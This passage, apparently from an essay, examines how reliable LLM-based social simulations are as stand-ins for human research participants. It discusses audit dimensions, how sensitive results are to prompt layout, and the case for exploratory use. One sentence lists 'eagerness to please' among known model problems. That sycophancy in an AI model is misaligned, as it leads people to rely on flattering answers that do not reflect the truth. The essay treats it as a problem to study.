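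The scheme leaves much to the researcher's judgement. Ye and colleagues treat the agents' level of activity as unrelated to real life, although real people differ in how often they post. A researcher with an inconvenient result could make the opposite choice and report a limited claim instead of a failed one. Writing down the choice in advance makes this harder but not impossible.

A complete audit is also impractical. TRAILS lists 13 dimensions. With two options for each, testing every combination takes 2¹³ = 8,192 versions, or about 246,000 runs at 30 runs per version. Varying one dimension at a time takes 14 versions and 420 runs, but it misses effects that appear only when several dimensions change together.

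A result can pass every audit check and still be wrong. All six models erred in the same direction on the Shin-Kori panel, so comparing them would have increased confidence in the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues agree that researchers need human data to tell whether a simulation resembles people.

### How far the defence holds

Defenders of these simulations can reply that the results of studies of people also depend on wording and procedure. The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed far less when they wrote down their own judgement first, but that doesn't make research on conformity worthless.

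The comparison works for changes that people would also notice, such as the moral description of the game, and a good simulation should respond to these about as much as people do. It doesn't work for the layout of a persona, which has no human equivalent. Even a badly worded survey records what real people said in reply to that wording, but if a simulation's answer changes with the layout, it isn't clear which version, if either, describes anyone.

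In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that small changes to a prompt can have large effects and list five problems to solve: too little variety, misrepresented groups, eagerness to please, reasoning unlike a person's, and failure in new situations. They consider all five tractable and suggest, for example, giving agents interviews with real people instead of a line of demographics. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones.

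Their best evidence, which includes GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments and Park's interview-based agents, concerns people who answered alone. It is much weaker evidence about societies of agents, in which agents respond to each other's replies and a disturbance can grow, as it did with GPT-5.2.

Exploratory use needs less validation than prediction, because people will test whatever the simulation suggests. In an invented example, 10 of 100 ideas for reducing hostility online would work. A simulation picks out 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 that wouldn't. A team that tests only these 35 ideas finds 8 good ones with about a third of the effort of testing all 100. A city that adopted one of the suggestions without testing it would choose an idea that doesn't work more than three times out of four.

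But the simulation is useful here only because it picks good ideas more often than bad ones. If its choices depended on the layout of the prompt, the 35 ideas would contain about 3.5 good ones, the same as a random draw. Exploration therefore needs some accuracy too, and a few reruns with another layout and another model are an easy way to check whether a suggestion is likely to be noise. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, warns of "lots of room for overinterpreting noise", but considers the potential benefits large enough to justify developing a rigorous method. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) suggests that whether to use language models at all may not be the central question.

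Follow-up studies correct false leads, but they can't recover an idea that the simulation never produced. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive that many, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always ask for 19 or 20. The median request among people is 17, so a researcher who explored the game with agents alone would rarely see the choices that at least half of people make.
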